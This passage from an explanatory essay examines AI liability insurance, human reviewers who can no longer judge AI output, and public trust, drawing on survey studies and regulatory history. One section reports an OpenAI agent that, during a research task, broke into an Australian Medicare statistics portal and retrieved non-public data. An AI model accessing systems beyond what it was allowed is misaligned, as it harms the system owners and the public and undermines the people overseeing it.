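Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, worries that the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI and that this causes patients anxiety and extra tests. The experiments did not measure either effect, but older research makes the worry about unnecessary care plausible. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly American heart patients in states that had limited malpractice liability with those in other states. The limits reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on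 deaths or complications, so some of the care had apparently protected doctors more than patients.

The bank's engineer could come under similar pressure if the bank added an AI reviewer. Approving a change it had flagged would look bad in court, while approving one it had cleared would look reasonable. If she could not judge the changes herself, she would be safest copying its verdict every time. That might reduce harm if the AI reviewer was good, but her own review would add nothing.

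### Insurance

An insurer can influence how carefully a company uses AI without understanding the system's individual decisions. Htin points out that premiums can work like Hand's test. If the bank paid $50 per change for insurance and the insurer offered a $30 discount for a $10 test, the bank would buy the test. Insurers also see claims from many customers, so they may notice a pattern of failures that each company would miss or prefer to hide. Insurance only encourages care if premiums reflect the risk. A bank that paid the same premium whatever it did would have less reason to be careful than one with no insurance.

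Many insurers would rather avoid the risk for now. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. A company whose insurer adopts them has to pay such claims from its own funds or buy separate cover. In Bauer's model, a supplier without cover has only 15% of its former insured limit available, so one previously insured for $1 million could pay $150,000.

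Specialist cover is available but can be narrow. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Under such a policy, an insurer might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for the errors it made at 95%. The bank's system could make one harmful change in 2,000 for years without triggering a payment, because that was its normal error rate.

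Insurance is hard to price because developers replace their systems so often that last year's claims may involve a product nobody uses any more. Failures can also happen together. If 1,000 banks have separate faults at different times, an insurer can cover the bad years of some with premiums from the others. But if they all use the same system and one update overcharges borrowers, they all claim at once. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts raised both problems at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026.

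The experts were discussing whether to make insurance against catastrophic AI risks compulsory, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. Operators must carry about $500 million in private insurance for each large reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, regardless of how the press judged the control-room staff.

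A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety and pay victims even if the company responsible went bankrupt. But the Price-Anderson Act also caps what the industry owes. Developers with such a cap would have no financial reason to prevent damage above it, just as they have none to prevent damage they couldn't pay for. The pool might also be small, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but far fewer companies building the most advanced AI. If six developers each contributed $1 billion, victims would share $6 billion. A weakness common to all six systems could also leave every contributor facing claims of its own at the same time.

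## What happens to trust when the approver cannot judge the work

The bank's borrowers never see the engineer's review. At most they know that a qualified person approves every change to the software, and some of them may feel safer for it. The fear that this trust will collapse rests on an argument in four steps:

1. People who cannot check a process themselves rely on it because someone competent vouches for it.
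2. Once that person can no longer judge the work, others can learn very little from her approval.
3. Sooner or later, people find this out.
4. They have no other way to tell sound systems from unsound ones, so they come to distrust both.

The second step is arithmetic and holds for the bank's engineer, but the other steps are claims about how people behave, and the evidence for them is patchy.

### What others can learn from an approval

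Suppose five out of 10,000 changes are harmful, and the engineer wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If she catches 80% of the harmful changes, she approves, on average, one harmful change and about 9,495 good ones. If she catches only 10%, she approves an average of 4.5 harmful changes, and the number of good changes she approves stays the same.

| | She catches 80% | She catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
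| Harmful changes before review | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harmful changes among those she approves | About 1 in 9,500 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Harmful changes among those she rejects | About 1 in 126 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Changes she approves out of 10,000 | About 9,496 | About 9,500 |

In the early period, a borrower who learned that she had approved a change could be almost five times as confident in it. In the later period, her approval should hardly affect his confidence. If her catch rate fell to 5%, he would learn nothing from her approval, because she would approve harmful changes as often as good ones.

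She approves almost the same number of changes in both periods, so a regulator who looked only at her rejection rate would think she was as strict as ever. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) calls oversight "compliance theatre" when the overseer can no longer judge the work.

The fourth step resembles a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they pay only an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose one bank's system makes a harmful change once in 2,000 times and another's once in 20,000, and each bank has an engineer who catches 10% of these changes. A borrower who knows only that both banks have a human reviewer has no reason to prefer the safer bank, so that bank gains no customers by being safer.

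Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose whether to use AI systems when some are poor. They found that a lack of information about quality harmed adoption, but even partial disclosure could help people make better decisions. The second bank might therefore keep its borrowers' confidence by publishing its system's error rate, even if its engineer never regained her skill.

### Trusting a person and relying on a thing

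In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's daily walk was so punctual that his neighbours are said to have set their clocks by it. If he had slept in one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. Someone can betray you only if they have accepted your trust or you have reason to expect their goodwill.

A borrower relies on the lending software as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks to tell the time. He may also trust the engineer who approves changes to the software, expecting her to care whether it overcharges him and to speak up if she has doubts. If she tells the bank that she can no longer judge the changes, he can still trust her to be honest, even though she is no longer a competent reviewer. If she keeps signing and lets everyone believe she has checked them, he has reason to feel betrayed when he finds out, even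 if the software never overcharged him.

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, reprinted from The Conversation, argues that trust requires both predictability and shared norms, and that AI offers neither. The claim about predictability is too strong, because Perrault's doctor can predict that the diagnostic system's results will usually be right even though she cannot explain them. The claim about norms is more persuasive, since a borrower has little basis for expecting goodwill from software. He can still expect it from the people who test the software and decide whether to keep using it.

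The essay recommends keeping humans involved for now but doubts that this can last as AI systems begin to act faster than people can intervene. People could then stop using AI for anything important, although the essay warns that their only option would be to trust it.

### What an unnamed professional adds

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) observes that companies and regulators often treat human oversight as a way to build trust. In objecting that such oversight makes flawed systems look legitimate, Green assumes that the public responds to the mere presence of an overseer.

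Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found evidence of this for decisions by public bodies. They showed 294 Americans short descriptions of a computer program that decided, for example, which potholes to fix or which prisoners to release. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100.

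The average rating was 8.94 when the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision. It was −3.86 when the organisation only notified citizens that a program made the decision, and −26.39 when it did neither. A separate group of 305 people gave decisions made by humans alone an average rating of −8.72.

Participants learned nothing about what the professional did or how many errors she could catch. Even so, her presence added about 11 points to a program's legitimacy compared with a notice, after allowing for other differences between the descriptions. Cutting the error rate by ten percentage points had about the same effect. Her presence made no clear difference to the legitimacy of decisions about potholes but added 19 points for parole, where an ineffective review could do far more harm.

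The same researchers found no such benefit for companies. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about programs that choose advertisements, suggest songs, remove videos, hire staff or pay insurance claims. In one of the four surveys that compared forms of governance, a professional overseer lowered the average rating by 6.5 points compared with a notice. In the other three, the overseer made no clear difference. Perhaps people expect a company's overseer to protect the company, but the surveys did not test this.

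The right to appeal to a review board helped more. When a decision went against someone, the average rating was −4.07 if no appeal was mentioned and 17.89 if one was. An appeal did not make up for basing a decision partly on race. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study in which the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

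An appeal could also help the bank's borrowers in practice, because a borrower who appeals brings information the engineer did not have when she approved the change, such as a statement showing a charge higher than his contract allows. But a review board could do little for someone whose complaint depended on judging the code.

Both sets of surveys used paid volunteers from an online marketplace, who do not represent the American public. The researchers did not tell any of them that an overseer had lost the ability to judge the work, so the results cannot show how people react to learning this.

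### Who did the work, and how well

Other studies suggest that people care a lot about whether a human did the work. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated how much they trusted a commenter. Average trust was 3.69 for the label "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI". The gap between the last two is small enough to be due to chance, so listing a human second added little, if any, trust.

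OwnYourAI's *Trust in artificial intelligence*, a summary by an AI vendor, describes a Hungarian survey experiment in which 2,100 participants generally trusted decisions more when a human took part, except in financial investment. If that exception extends to loans, the engineer's signature may matter less to borrowers than a doctor's does to patients.

Patients seem especially attached to human judgement. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human clinician, but only 26% signed up for one by a computer, even though the researchers had told them that both were equally accurate. In another experiment, with 1,762 American adults, people trusted a doctor less if she used AI. A hospital might therefore lose patients if it discloses that it uses an AI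 system, even one that improves their care.

These findings support the first step of the argument, since people value a human who vouches for the work. But they weaken the fourth step, because people who pay little attention to accuracy may not react much when they learn that a reviewer is inaccurate.

The size of any such effect probably depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people judge humans and algorithms similarly at scheduling work, but consider algorithms less fair at hiring or evaluating staff. It also cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all. Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things.

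### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
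|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in San Francisco) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
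| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The responsible minister's team informs the prime minister's office |

The breach did little damage. The agent viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

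Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and also complained about how the government had found out. OpenAI had sent an email to a public mailbox 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that Albanese told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness four days after its staff found the email, and two of those days were a weekend.

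The government was not entirely open either, and the public had to wait for information from both Services Australia and OpenAI. While the government was still investigating the breach, a senior Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement.

This case shows that a company can damage trust through its conduct after a failure, even when the failure harms almost nobody. It cannot show what happens when people discover that an approval was empty, because nobody had approved the agent's individual steps. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, and that people obey the law mainly because of how officials have treated them or those close to them. He adds that transparency can hurt as well as help, because it makes occasional mistakes widely known. That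 gives a company a reason to keep quiet about a mistake, but its silence harms it if the mistake comes out anyway.

Australia's response was also more specific than the fourth step predicts. The government set up a taskforce, began to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime, and gained another argument for the AI safety law it plans for 2027. These measures concern one company's conduct and the rules for such incidents, and do not reject AI in general.

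### How medicines and aircraft earned reliance

The main objection to the trust argument is that people already rely on many things that neither they nor anyone they know could check. In Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault*, the technology executive Nicolas Economou points out that someone could watch a car being built from start to finish and still not know whether it was safe. Drivers consult crash-test ratings instead. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which produces well-known American ratings, and they lose money if unsafe cars receive good ones.

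People came to rely on medicines and aircraft in this way slowly, and often after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, and no law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress required evidence of safety the following year. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

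Kelsey could tell that the company had not shown thalidomide to be safe, even though she did not know it caused birth defects, and she had the authority to make the company wait. The bank's engineer can often tell when a change has not been shown to be safe, but her approval will earn the same respect only if she can refuse without losing her job.

Airlines became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes and pilots could report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to do so in confidence through NASA, which has no power to punish them. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that passengers' risk of dying on a flight, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Few passengers know these figures, but they do know that crashes are rare and that they would hear about one in the news.

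The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an approver can no longer judge the work. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane but left much of the work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the agency had known too little about the automated system to assess it independently. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, and Europe's regulator did its own review before letting it fly again.

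Regulators abroad stopped relying on an approval once they doubted the approver, which is consistent with the argument. But they could tell aircraft models apart, and people kept flying in other planes. Distrust is more likely to spread to sound systems when nobody can tell them from faulty ones. This danger is greater with AI because developers replace systems every few months and many errors never make the news.

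### Is there a trust crisis?

Surveys show widespread wariness of AI, though they rarely cover the people who approve its work. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it.

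Americans' concern about AI has levelled off more recently. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 but close to the 52% recorded in 2023.

The public also has mixed views of those who run or regulate AI. A Gallup survey for Bentley University in May 2025 found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least to some extent to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. Pew asked people in 25 countries that year whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

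GKI's *Trust may be the key to the spread of artificial intelligence* found that 22% of 1,000 people in Hungary considered AI-generated content reliable and 36% were sceptical, with the rest in between. Frequent users trusted it more, perhaps because experience reassured them or because sceptics used it less. Such answers may also reflect broader attitudes, since Goldberg, Möller and de Vreese linked perceptions of automated decisions to trust and political views in a survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries.

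These surveys do not show a crisis, which would mean a steep fall in trust or people abandoning systems that serve them well. But they all predate the attack on Hugging Face and the disclosure of the Medicare breach, so they cannot rule out a fall since then. They also cannot show how people would react if they learned that reviewers no longer understood what they signed. For now there is better evidence of the opposite problem, in which people give a public body credit for having an overseer without knowing whether she can do the job.

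Researchers could test the prediction. They could tell one group of borrowers that an engineer approves every change, and a second group that she also misses nine in ten harmful changes. A third group would hear both facts and the system's measured error rate. If trust fell in the second group but recovered in the third when the error rate was low, a bank with a sound system could be honest about its reviewer's limits and keep borrowers' trust by also disclosing the error rate.
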